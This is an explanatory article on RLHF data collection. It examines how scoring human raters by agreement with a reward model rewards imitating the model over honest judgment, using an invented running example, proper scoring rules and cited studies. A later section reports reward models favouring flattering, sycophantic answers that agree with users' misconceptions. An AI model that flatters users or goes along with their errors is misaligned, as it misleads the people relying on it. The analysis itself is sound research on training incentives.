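# Raters who predict the reward model instead of judging honestly

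## How raters are scored against a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of what those systems write. A rater reads a question and two answers, then marks the better answer. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second AI system, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people prefer. They then train the chatbot using the reward model's predictions, which cost far less than asking people every time.

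The company or research group that collects the ratings (the operator) can use the reward model as a quick check on which raters to trust. The model can label any pair of answers, so the operator can count how often each rater's choice matches the model's label. Once a rater's pay or influence over training depends on that count, the rater can raise it either by examining the answers carefully and reporting an honest judgment, or by guessing the model's label and reporting the guess. Where guessing earns more, ratings drift toward repeating what the model has already learned, and the operator pays for information it already had.

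### From ratings to a reward model

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model, and optimising the chatbot against it. The fitting step determines which label the reward model will give.

A reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer at the end that outputs one number. That number, r(x, y), scores answer y to question x. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, give the standard training rule. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts a gap in scores into a probability of winning a comparison:

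P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Each rating contributes a loss of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), and training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. If the chosen answer already leads by two points, the loss is 0.13 and training changes the scores little. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13, and training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's.

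The reward model's label for a pair of answers is the one it scores higher. The training rule doesn't refer to which answer is actually better, so a model trained on raters who like length or flattery will learn to reward length or flattery. Developers also tend to repeat the cycle. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how people can rate the updated chatbot's answers and how the new ratings can refine the reward model. So in a project that lasts a while, an earlier reward model is usually available when raters start work.

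### Why operators score raters

Careful reading takes time, and the operator sees only the final rating. Casper and colleagues note that paying raters per example gives them a reason to cut corners, and that knowledge workers increasingly use chatbots to do their tasks.

Raters' work is hard to check because a comparison of two essays or two pieces of advice often has no known right answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some ratings do not reflect a settled preference. In a small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and made the same choice 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. A surprising rating may therefore come from a careless rater, a careful rater with unusual taste, or a rater who would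 choose differently on another day.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe expert inspection as the industry's most relied-on way to check raters. They model a rater who pays attention to some share of the items and labels the rest at random, and they calculate how many ratings an ideal inspector must examine to detect the random labeling. On three of four preference datasets, the inspector needed roughly 100 to 500 ratings because most pairs were close calls. For a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week, that means checking a few hundred every week. An operator who can afford that could have the experts do the rating instead, whereas a reward model can check all 1,000 pairs for almost nothing.

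The operator rewards a good score with money or weight. Each rating's loss is multiplied by the rater's weight, so a rater with weight 2 changes the model as much as two raters with weight 1. *Match pay* means any reward, in money or weight, that rises when a rating agrees with the reward model.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study raters who try to gain as much weight as they can over many rounds. They write that current practice gives all raters equal weight. They propose reducing each rater's weight according to the squared gap between the probabilities the rater stated and what customers turned out to prefer. The outcome therefore comes from customers rather than a model. The squared gap is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. *Strategyproof Reinforcement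 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the separate problem of raters who want to bend the finished system toward their own views.

### Frozen, live and left-out models

A *reference answer* is what the operator scores a rating against. When a reward model supplies it, the rater's score depends heavily on whose ratings trained that model.

A frozen reward model finished training before the scored ratings began, so the rater can learn to predict its labels but cannot change them. Patterns the rater finds in those labels in the first week still help in the tenth. If the model is repeatedly retrained, though, it is frozen only between retrainings, and this month's model may have been trained on the same rater's answers from last month.

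A live reward model trains on the same rater answers it scores, so a rater can shift the model's labels as well as anticipate them. Someone who always picks the longer answer moves the model slightly toward preferring longer answers, and that person's later picks then match the model's a little more often. The size of the effect depends on the rater's share of the data. Min and colleagues estimate such effects with influence functions, which calculate how the model's error on a chosen validation set would change if one training rating counted slightly more. One rating is a small part of the 15,000 they trained on. A rater who supplies a tenth of all ratings on tax questions has more influence, at least on those questions, and a habit shared by many raters has more still.

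A left-out model trains on everyone's answers except those of the rater it scores, so the rater has no direct influence on the labels. The rater can still predict them by predicting the other raters' preferences as the model has learned them. Training a separate model for each of several hundred raters would be expensive, but an operator can divide the raters into a few groups and score each group against a model trained on the other groups' answers.

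### What operators are known to do

Commercial software lets operators measure how closely raters agree with a model. HumanSignal's *Members dashboard*, a documentation page for the labelling tool Label Studio, describes a table with a column called Prediction Agreement, which compares each annotator's labels with a model's predictions on the same tasks. The column is hidden by default. The table also has a switch for pausing an annotator, and a separate grid can show agreement between every pair of people and models. The documentation doesn't link Prediction Agreement to the switch or to pay, so customers decide how to use the number.

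*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying raters a base wage plus a bonus for passing check questions. A reward model that is already trained and fixed is used to choose these questions, which are the pairs where its preference probability is farthest from one half. For most of the six preference datasets examined, the model's label matched the human one on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. In a trial with 90 people on the Prolific platform, these questions separated accurate from inaccurate raters better than the usual attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. The questions catch raters who click at random, but careful raters and those who imitate the reward model both pass, because honest judgment and imitation mostly lead to the same answer on these pairs.

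Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, let a live model set the weights. Their method trains the chatbot directly on the ratings without a separate reward model, but the scoring works in the same way. Each rater has a reliability η, the estimated share of that rater's labels that are correct. For each label the method computes a confidence

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)),

where p is the current model's probability that the rater's choice is the better answer. The label then counts in training with weight w and the opposite label with weight 1 − w, and the rater's new η is the average of w over all their labels. Choices that the model already rates as probable therefore raise a rater's reliability, and reliability gives the rater's next labels more weight. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human raters, the method lifted a Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark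 from 36.7% to 41.1%. Those raters had finished before the method existed, so none of them had a reason to tailor answers to it. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also weights comparisons by rater reliability, but it estimates reliability from consensus among the raters.

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, is a large working system with the same structure outside AI training. Users rate short notes as helpful or not, and an algorithm turns the ratings into a final status. According to the 2024 version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a rater's score is essentially the share of their ratings that matched the final status, minus a heavy penalty for calling abusive notes helpful. The second round of scoring excludes ratings from anyone who scores below 0.66. Only ratings made before the status appeared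 count toward the score, so raters can't copy the verdict, but they can still try to predict it. The essay *Community Notes by X* objects that the system asks users both to rate honestly and to predict the algorithm's verdict, and that these instructions can conflict. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), some of whose authors work at X, proposes using these ratings to train language models, which would bring the scoring system into AI training.

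Published accounts of preference-data pipelines mostly describe operators checking raters against other people. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese-language reward models, required pairs of annotators working independently to reach 90% agreement, with reviewers above them. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI selected raters for agreement with its own researchers. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses an independent reward model to check preference labels, including human ones, but it filters the data and does not grade the raters. No public documentation shows whether any large AI laboratory sets raters' pay or weight by agreement with a reward model. The case against match pay therefore applies to a design that researchers have proposed and that existing software makes easy to run, and is not evidence that a particular company's data is flawed.

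### A running example

A small invented example makes the conflict exact. Its numbers are an illustration, not measurements.

A rater compares two answers, each equally likely to be the better one. A rater who judges with care picks the better answer 80% of the time, with the effort valued at 0.05. The reward model's label is right 70% of the time, and its errors are independent of the rater's. The rater also sees a *cheap signal*, a cue that takes little effort to notice. In this example it takes none, as when the cue is which answer is longer. The cue predicts the model's label 90% of the time and carries no other information about quality. The independence assumption suits a frozen or left-out model better than a live one, whose errors would come to resemble the rater's own.

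The operator pays a rater 1 for each match with the model. An honest rater is right 80% of the time and the model 70%, so they match 62% of the time, when both are right (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). A rater who follows the cue matches the model 90% of the time but picks the better answer only 66% of the time, when the cue matches a correct model label (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63) or differs from a wrong one (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03).

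| | Honest judgment | Imitation | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better answer | 80% | 66% | 50% |
| Matches the model's label | 62% | 90% | 50% |
| Effort cost | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Average pay minus effort | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Match pay, which rewards raters for agreeing with the reward model's label, pays more for honest judgment than for random guessing, the kind of carelessness that Liu, Wang and colleagues have in mind. But a rater can earn more than an honest judge by following any cue that predicts the model's label more than 57% of the time. This incentive would remain even if careful judgment took no effort. When the rater's judgment and the cue point to different answers, the model's label agrees with the cue about 85% of the time, so the rater earns more by ignoring their own judgment.

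The operator loses more information than the drop in accuracy from 80% to 66% suggests. Before any rating, the model's label has a 70% chance of being right. An honest rating raises that chance to 90% if it agrees with the label and lowers it to 37% if it disagrees. An imitator's rating leaves it at 70% either way.

Weighting labels by estimated reliability produces the same ranking, with the imitator above the honest rater. Under the reliability formula of Cao and colleagues, if the model has a fixed 70% confidence in each of its labels, a rater with reliability η should match it on 0.7η + 0.3(1 − η) of the items. The honest rater matches it on 62%, which gives η = 0.80, the rater's true reliability. The imitator matches it on 90%, but even a flawless rater would match it on only 70%, so the imitator's estimate rises to the maximum of 1. Every label from the imitator then gets full weight,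 while the honest rater's labels get 0.90 when they agree with the model and 0.63 when they do not. Cao and colleagues prove that their estimates converge on true reliability if the model is perfectly calibrated, as it is in this example. But they assume each rater has one error rate for all items, and an imitator's errors cluster where the model is wrong.

A simple cutoff does no better. Applying the 0.66 threshold from Community Notes to these numbers would exclude the honest rater at 0.62 and admit the imitator at 0.90.

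## What a truthful scoring rule rewards when the model supplies the outcome

Proper scoring rules make it most profitable for forecasters to state their true beliefs about the outcome they are scored on. If a reward model supplies that outcome, the rater's most profitable report is an honest forecast of the reward model's output. Replacing a crude score, such as 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, with a proper scoring rule therefore does not by itself make it most profitable for raters to report their honest judgment.

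### Why squared error rewards honest forecasts

Proper scoring rules apply to probabilities, so suppose the operator asks each rater for the chance q that answer A is better than answer B. The outcome o, observed later, is 1 if A was better and 0 if B was. The operator then scores the rater with a loss that depends on q and o. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, call a loss proper if a forecaster who believes the chance is p minimizes their expected loss by reporting q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss.

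Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes an operator who gives a rater weight 1 for a forecast within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rater believes A has a 60% chance of being better. Reporting 0.6 earns 0.5 when A turns out better and 0 when it doesn't, an average of 0.3. Reporting 0.8 earns 1 when A turns out better and 0 when it doesn't, an average of 0.6, so the rater doubles their expected weight by exaggerating.

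Squared error, (q − o)², has no such loophole. A rater with belief p expects a loss of

p(q − 1)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the rater's report. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected loss. A rater who believes 80% expects to lose 0.16 by reporting 0.8, 0.17 by reporting 0.9 and 0.20 by reporting 1.

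The same algebra works for any numerical outcome Y, wherever Y comes from. The expected value of (q − Y)² is (q − E[Y])² plus the variance of Y, so the best report is E[Y], the average value the rater expects Y to take.

### Replacing the truth with the model's label

Let the outcome now be the reward model's label. The best report becomes the chance that the model prefers A.

In the running example, a careful rater is right 80% of the time but matches the model's label only 62% of the time. A rater who has judged A better and sees no cue therefore reports a 0.62 probability that A is better while believing it is 0.80. If the operator scores reports against the model's stated probability (0.7 for whichever answer it scores higher), the best report falls to 0.55.

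This shading does limited damage. The report still favours A, and an operator who knows the model's error rate can undo the distortion. The cheap signal, which predicts the model's label 90% of the time, does more harm. Suppose it points to A. For a rater who judged A better, the chance that the model chooses A rises from 0.62 to

(0.62 × 0.9) / (0.62 × 0.9 + 0.38 × 0.1) = 0.94.

For a rater who judged B better, the chance starts at 0.38 and rises to

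(0.38 × 0.9) / (0.38 × 0.9 + 0.62 × 0.1) = 0.85.

Both raters report that A is very likely. Careful judgment in favour of B lowers the reported probability by nine points, which still leaves it far above one half. An operator who records whichever option has a forecast above one half would therefore record the cue's answer every time.

The score also gives the rater little reason to read the answers. Suppose pay is 1 minus the squared error. A rater who uses only the cue reports 0.90 and expects to lose 0.090 per pair. Adding careful judgment reduces the expected loss to 0.088, saving 0.002, but the effort costs 0.05. The operator would have to multiply the stakes by about 26 to make the effort worthwhile. If the true outcome were used for scoring instead, a rater using only the cue would report 0.66 and expect to lose 0.224. Adding careful judgment would reduce the expected loss to 0.149,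 saving 0.075, which is more than the effort costs.

### Hao and Duan's weight update

Hao and Duan used squared error in a system that adjusts raters' influence over many rounds. Every rater starts with weight 1, and each round has four steps.

1. Each rater reports a probability for every pair of answers in the round.
2. The system averages the reports, counting each rater in proportion to their weight, and trains the chatbot on the averages.
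3. The system learns the outcome for each pair.
4. The system multiplies each rater's weight by 1 − α × (the rater's average squared error in that round).

The step size α controls how fast weights fall. With one pair per round and α = 0.1, a rater who reports 0.8 for an answer keeps 99.6% of their weight if that answer wins and 93.6% if it loses. Weights never rise, so a rater gains influence by losing weight more slowly than the others.

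The proof of truthfulness begins with a single round. For a rater with weight w, belief p and report q, the expected weight after the round is

w × [1 − α(q − p)² − αp(1 − p)],

which is largest at q = p. The proof then extends to the whole series. Each later weight is a multiple of the current one, so a misreport now lowers the expected weight in every later round too. A rater who wants the largest total weight over all rounds should report honestly from start to finish.

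Extending the result in this way requires an independence assumption. If a win for A today made a rater's future forecasts more accurate, weight would be worth more to the rater after an A win, and the rater would gain by leaning towards A. In *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) explicitly make a similar assumption for a related mechanism, that each forecaster's beliefs about different rounds are independent.

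Hao and Duan also prove that the system learns to give more weight to accurate raters. Its *regret* is the total squared error of the weighted average minus that of the single best rater in hindsight. With N raters, T rounds and α = (2/3)√(2 ln N / T), regret is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). The proof uses the sum of all weights, which falls every round by an amount tied to the raters' weighted average error. The sum can't fall below the best rater's own weight, which shrinks slowly, so the weighted average error can't exceed the best rater's error by much for long.

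With five raters, the bound is about 60 over 500 rounds, or 0.12 per round. Over 50,000 rounds, it falls to about 0.012 per round. Equal weighting has no such guarantee, because if one rater is always right and the others are usually wrong, the average can trail the best rater by a constant amount every round.

The outcomes in these proofs come from outside the system. In the 2024 paper, they are customers' experiences of the updated chatbot. The extended version of May 2026 uses physical facts that someone can verify later. In one application, raters report whether a road is congested, and the operator checks their reports against delayed data from nearly 40,000 sensors in California's roads. In another, they report whether a radio channel was in use. A comparison of two essays has no verification of this sort, and Hao and Duan note that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks, such as those on Amazon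 Mechanical Turk, don't either.

An operator without customers or sensors to supply outcomes may still have a reward model, and the update runs just as well on its labels. Both theorems still hold, but they now apply to predicting those labels. Raters truthfully forecast the label, and the system learns to follow the raters who forecast it best, who are not necessarily the most accurate judges.

The published experiments don't test how people respond to the rule. The 2026 simulations used five artificial raters of different accuracy, and the most accurate held over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. Hao and Duan also trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to recognise busy radio channels from about 500,000 recorded transmissions. Their weighting outperformed the five alternatives they tried, but the reports came from radio measurements rather than people.

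### Weighting rules that reward misreporting

Hao and Duan prove that two common ways of setting weights are not truthful. One is *expectation-maximization*, which estimates the right answers and the raters' reliability together when both are unknown. It estimates the right answers from the reports, giving more weight to raters with higher estimated reliability. It then re-estimates each rater's reliability from how often they agreed with those answers, and repeats.

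Suppose four raters choose A and a fifth has read the answers carefully and favours B. The algorithm starts by assuming that every rater is right 70% of the time. If the fifth rater also reports A, the algorithm gives A a 98.6% chance of being right, and the rater gets credit for that 98.6%. If the rater reports B, A's chance is still 92.7%, so the rater gets credit for only the remaining 7.3%. Siding with the majority earns more credit however sure the rater is of B, because the algorithm's only evidence about the answers is the reports themselves. The algorithm can also follow a wrong majority in every round, as it can in another construction by Hao and Duan, where one rater is always right and all the others, at least two of them, always give the opposite answer.

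The reliability formula of Cao and colleagues rewards raters who agree with the model for the same reason. It uses the model's confidence in place of the other raters' votes.

*Hedge*, the other scheme, does use true outcomes. It multiplies each weight by e^(−η × squared error), where η is the learning rate. This function flattens as errors grow, so a gamble between a small and a large error in a single round gives a higher expected weight than a certain error of the same average size. A rater who wants the highest expected weight therefore gains by taking risks. With η = 1, a rater who believes A has an 80% chance should report about 90%. With η = 0.1, the best report is about 81%, so a low learning rate almost removes the incentive to exaggerate.

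Hao and Duan's factor, 1 − α × error, avoids this because it falls linearly with the error. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) gives the general reason. When a rater's influence is a linear function of a proper loss, maximising expected influence means minimising expected loss.

### Total weight and share of influence

The truthfulness proof applies to a rater who wants a large raw weight, as a rater would if the operator paid a fixed sum per unit of weight. A rater who wants influence over the chatbot cares instead about their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight would leave each person's influence unchanged. Freeman and colleagues make this objection to earlier work on raw weights.

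They also show that the difference can change the best report. Their example uses the multiplicative weights update, a standard algorithm that is the same as Hao and Duan's rule when used with squared error. One forecaster believes A has a 50% chance of winning, while all the others report that A is impossible. If A wins, the others lose a lot of weight, so each unit of the first forecaster's weight becomes a larger share of the total. That forecaster therefore gains by reporting a chance above 50%. With three forecasters, the best report is only slightly higher, at about 0.51 for a step size of 0.1 and 0.53 for a step size of 0.5.

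Freeman and colleagues repair the rule by charging each forecaster for their loss relative to the group's:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss)).

The average weights forecasters by their current shares, so the new shares still add up to one. A forecaster's expected share now falls linearly as their own loss rises, so honest reporting is the best strategy for anyone who cares about the next round. With K forecasters and T rounds, regret is at most 2√(T ln K). The change seems to sacrifice little performance. On forecasts of American football games from two seasons of a FiveThirtyEight contest, each with 267 games, the modified rule performed almost identically to the multiplicative weights update when both received the same reports.

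Freeman and colleagues found that raters who look further ahead can still gain by misreporting under this rule, though only by negligible amounts in the examples they found. They left open whether any method could be truthful for such raters and also have average regret that shrinks to zero. Komiyama and colleagues found one five years later. For each past round, their method picks one forecaster at random and gives that forecaster a penalty point with probability 1/2 + (loss)/4. It redraws all the points each time and follows the forecaster with the fewest. A lower expected loss always lowers the chance of a penalty, so honesty maximises the chance of selection in every future round. Regret grows in proportion to √(TN), up to a logarithmic factor.

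Komiyama and colleagues point out that truthful rules let forecasters spend their time getting better information instead of strategizing. When the outcome is a reward model's label, the useful information is about the reward model. These methods correct for raters' interest in their own weight, but they take the outcome as given.

### When the outcome contains errors

A reward model that is right 70% of the time might seem to be just a noisy version of the truth, and Hao and Duan have a result for noisy outcomes. They suppose that verification gives the wrong answer with probability ε, which must be below one half. A rater with belief p then does best to report

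(1 − 2ε)p + ε.

The distance between this report and p is ε × |1 − 2p|, which is never more than ε. With p = 0.80 and ε = 0.30, the rater reports 0.62, as in the running example without the cue. This report is 0.18 away from p, within the limit of 0.30.

The same result bounds the damage to accuracy, since noise adds at most 2ε to the average regret per round, where ε is the error rate. This is useful for an occasionally faulty sensor, because a 1% error rate adds at most 0.02. For a reward model with a 30% error rate, the bound is 0.60. The guarantee has no value at that level, because a system that answered 50% on every question would have a squared error of only 0.25.

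The more serious difficulty is that the errors must be independent from one item to the next and independent of what the raters report. A road sensor that fails at random meets this condition, but a reward model does not, because its errors depend on the answers it scores. A model that favours longer answers makes its mistakes on pairs where the longer answer is worse, and anyone who can see which answer is longer can partly predict those mistakes.

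In the running example, the cue points to the better answer on 66% of pairs, and the model's label is wrong on only about 5% of those. On the other 34%, the cue points to the worse answer and the label is wrong about 79% of the time. The overall error rate is still 30%, but the errors are concentrated on pairs where the cue misleads.

Suppose a rater's careful judgment favours B while the cue points to A. From that judgment alone, the rater believes A has a 20% chance of being better, or 33% if the rater also treats the cue as weak evidence of quality. The report with the highest expected score is 0.85, which differs from the rater's honest belief by 0.65 or 0.52, well beyond the supposed limit of 0.30.

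A live reward model also violates the other half of the condition, that its errors be independent of the rater's reports, because it trains on the ratings it scores.

### One hundred rounds

The weight update turns small differences in error into large differences in influence. Suppose an honest rater and an imitator both start with weight 1 and rate one pair per round for 100 rounds, with a step size of 0.1. The honest rater reports 0.8 for the answer they judged better, and the imitator reports 0.9 for the answer the cue points to.

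The honest rater's squared error against the model's label is 0.04 on the 62% of pairs where the two agree and 0.64 on the rest, for an average of 0.268. The imitator's is 0.01 on 90% of pairs and 0.81 on the rest, for an average of 0.090. The honest rater therefore keeps an average of 97.3% of their weight each round, and the imitator keeps 99.1%. If rounds are independent, each rater's expected weight after 100 rounds is that average fraction raised to the 100th power. The table also includes a rater who judges carefully but lowers every report to 0.62.

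| | Average error against the model | Weight after 100 rounds | Average error against the truth | Weight after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rater, reports 0.80 | 0.268 | 0.066 | 0.160 | 0.199 |
| Careful rater, shades to 0.62 | 0.236 | 0.092 | 0.192 | 0.143 |
| Imitator, reports 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.405 | 0.282 | 0.057 |

The imitator ends with about 6 times the honest rater's weight when their reports are scored against the model. If the same reports are scored against the truth instead, the honest rater ends with about 3.5 times the imitator's weight.

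Part of the honest rater's lead comes from the imitator's overconfidence. The cue's answer is the better one 66% of the time, not 90%. An imitator who knew that operators were scoring against the truth would report 0.66, and the honest rater's lead would shrink to a factor of about 1.9. When the model supplies the outcome, shading raises the careful rater's final weight by about 40%, but the imitator still ends with more than 4 times as much weight.

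Combining the cue with careful judgment would be slightly better than imitation alone. After carefully reading 100 pairs of answers, a rater who reports 0.94 when the cue and their own judgment agree, and 0.85 when they conflict, ends with about 2% more weight than the imitator.

A good reputation doesn't protect an honest rater for long either. Hao and Duan prove that a more accurate newcomer overtakes an established rater in expected weight within ln(R) / (α × Δ) rounds, where R is the established rater's initial advantage and Δ is the gap in their average errors. They present this as a strength because good new raters can rise quickly. But if the model supplies the outcomes, the result also applies to new raters who imitate the model. An imitator who starts with a tenth of an honest rater's weight overtakes that rater in expected weight within 130 rounds.

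### The yes-man problem

Economists have found the same problem in how firms manage employees. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) models firms that evaluate workers by a supervisor's opinion because no objective measure exists. Workers in the model conform to what they think the supervisor believes. The firm gives them this incentive through performance pay, which it needs to get them to make an effort.

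*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives a plain version of the model. A boss wants to know some number X, such as the best setting for a machine. An employee can work to estimate X, and harder work makes the estimate more accurate. The boss has a rougher estimate of their own. If nobody will ever learn more about X, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's estimate. When a reward model is used to score raters, its output corresponds to the boss's rougher estimate.

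Suppose the boss's estimate is right on average and the employee has no idea what it is. Under squared error, the employee then scores best by reporting honestly, because the best guess at the boss's number is also the best guess at X. Once the employee picks up a hint of the boss's view, the two guesses differ and the report moves towards the boss's estimate. Yes-or-no labels are a little worse, since a rater lowers an honest 0.80 to 0.62 even without a hint. But in both settings most of the damage comes from the hint, which a rater can get with little effort.

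Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. For an operator, this would mean paying raters a flat rate and giving them equal weight. In the running example, flat pay removes the reward for following the cue, but also any financial reason to spend 0.05 on careful judgment. Prendergast also concluded that conformity is likely to make decision-making more centralised, which makes sense if workers' reports mostly repeat what those at the top already think.

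Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* by showing that well-designed contracts, which they call integrity contracts, can secure both effort and honesty in Prendergast's setting. The conflict between the two therefore comes from the form of the contract, and firms can avoid it even when they have only the boss's opinion to check a worker's report against.

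The running example gives some reason to think that raters' honest judgments can be recovered too. When the cue points to A, a rater scored by squared error reports 0.94 if their careful judgment agrees and 0.85 if it doesn't. An operator who could see the cue and knew how accurate the cue, the model and the rater were could work out the judgment from the report. But the operator would have to know which cues the rater was using, and would need to raise the stakes about 26-fold to make the judgment worth the rater's effort.

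## How a rater learns to predict the model

The yes-man problem starts when the employee picks up a hint of the boss's view. A rater can pick up hints about a reward model's labels from visible features of the answers that the labels follow, from feedback on past ratings, or from a tool, such as a chatbot, that produces similar labels. The hint doesn't have to be very good, since the break-even point for imitation in the running example is only 57%.

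### Matching without looking

The ESP Game was an online game for labelling images, and Google ran its best-known version. It paired strangers, showed both the same image and gave them points when they typed the same word. Labels the image already had were displayed as off-limits. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, built a program that played with human partners using only the off-limits words, without access to the images.

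For each word t that it might type, the program calculated

P(t) × P(s₁ already listed | t comes next) × P(s₂ already listed | t comes next) × …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the off-limits words. The probabilities came from counts in the label lists of other images. The program then typed the words in order of probability. Given "car" and "suv", it tried "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck".

In 205 test games covering 1,335 images, the program matched its partner on 69% of the images. On the 1,105 images that had at least one off-limits word, it matched on 81%. These figures imply that it matched on only about one in ten of the remaining images, so nearly all of its success came from the earlier labels.

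The program made about four guesses per image on average, and only 17% of the words it guessed produced a match. A rater comparing two answers gets only one guess, but a random guess is right half the time. The words people agreed on were seldom wrong, but many were redundant. Of the images labelled "guy", 81% were also labelled "man". Robertson and colleagues concluded that players could agree without understanding the image at all.

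### Cues in the answers

A rater usually can't see earlier labels for a pair of answers, but can see the answers themselves. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers cues that a computer can count: characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type, and the share of an answer's words that repeat the question. A person can compare two answers on most of these in a second or two.

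In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly models respond to such cues. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one version was longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while the rest stayed roughly the same. Four reward models and three commercial chatbots then chose between the versions, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models preferred the list version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

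On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. If a cue and the model both split evenly between the two answers, a correlation of 0.36 means the cue predicts the model's label 68% of the time. That is well below the 90% in the running example but enough for a rater to gain by imitating the model.

The 89.5% figure for lists is probably close to the highest the model would reach, because the two versions in each pair had much the same content, whereas ordinary pairs also differ in accuracy and completeness. People also prefer lists. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters had chosen the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer contained one, and reward models and people disagreed less about lists than about any other feature studied.

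Length is a less reliable cue than its reputation suggests. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths problems with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words and a padded correct answer of about 480 words. An older model did no better than chance at choosing the shorter correct answer over the wrong one, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, showed the opposite pattern and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that scores stop rising much with length beyond roughly 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and that some of the link between length and score is legitimate because longer answers can contain more information. A rater who always picks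 the longer answer will therefore predict some models well and others badly.

Confident wording is a more consistent cue. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. In the same tests, the reward models were also sensitive to the writing style of particular language models, but the average correlation was only about 0.1, too weak to help a rater much.

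Reward models also tend to favour answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that, for a substantial share of questions containing a misconception, sampled answers that went along with the misconception scored higher on average than those that corrected it.

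A rater may not learn about such preferences from written rules. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), an AI system called Gemma judged answers under a constitution, a document of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model fitted to those judgments still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Someone who had read only the constitution would have mispredicted how that model judged flattering answers, and would have needed to see some of its labels to do better.

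### Feedback and suggestions

Each pair has only two answers, so a rater who learns whether their choice matched the model's label also learns the label. Suppose the rater suspects that the model favors longer answers. If length predicts the label 90% of the time, it will typically predict nine labels out of ten correctly, while a cue unrelated to the label would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time. The rater can then test formatting, confidence and flattery on the same ten pairs without rating anything new. But a rater who tests ten unrelated cues has about a 10% chance of finding one that gets nine or more right by luck, and would need a second batch of pairs to rule it out.

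A rater learns less from a total, such as the weekly percentage on an agreement dashboard, because they can test only one strategy at a time. But if one strategy scores much higher than another, the rater needs few pairs to notice. In the running example, a rater who judges 20 pairs carefully and follows the cue on the next 20 will see a higher score for the second batch about 98% of the time. Hiding the dashboard doesn't fully solve this, since match pay is itself a score. Paying late and in large batches slows the learning, but raters can still compare payments.

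These figures come from calculations, not observations of raters. In experiments, researchers have looked more closely at a more direct form of feedback, in which the person sees the model's answer before choosing.

In Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 410 crowdworkers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw tags suggested by a language model, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. In the main experiment, a majority of unaided workers chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had suggested, compared with 81% to 87% for workers who saw the suggestions. All five workers chose the suggested tag 8% of the time when unaided and 38% when the form had it highlighted.

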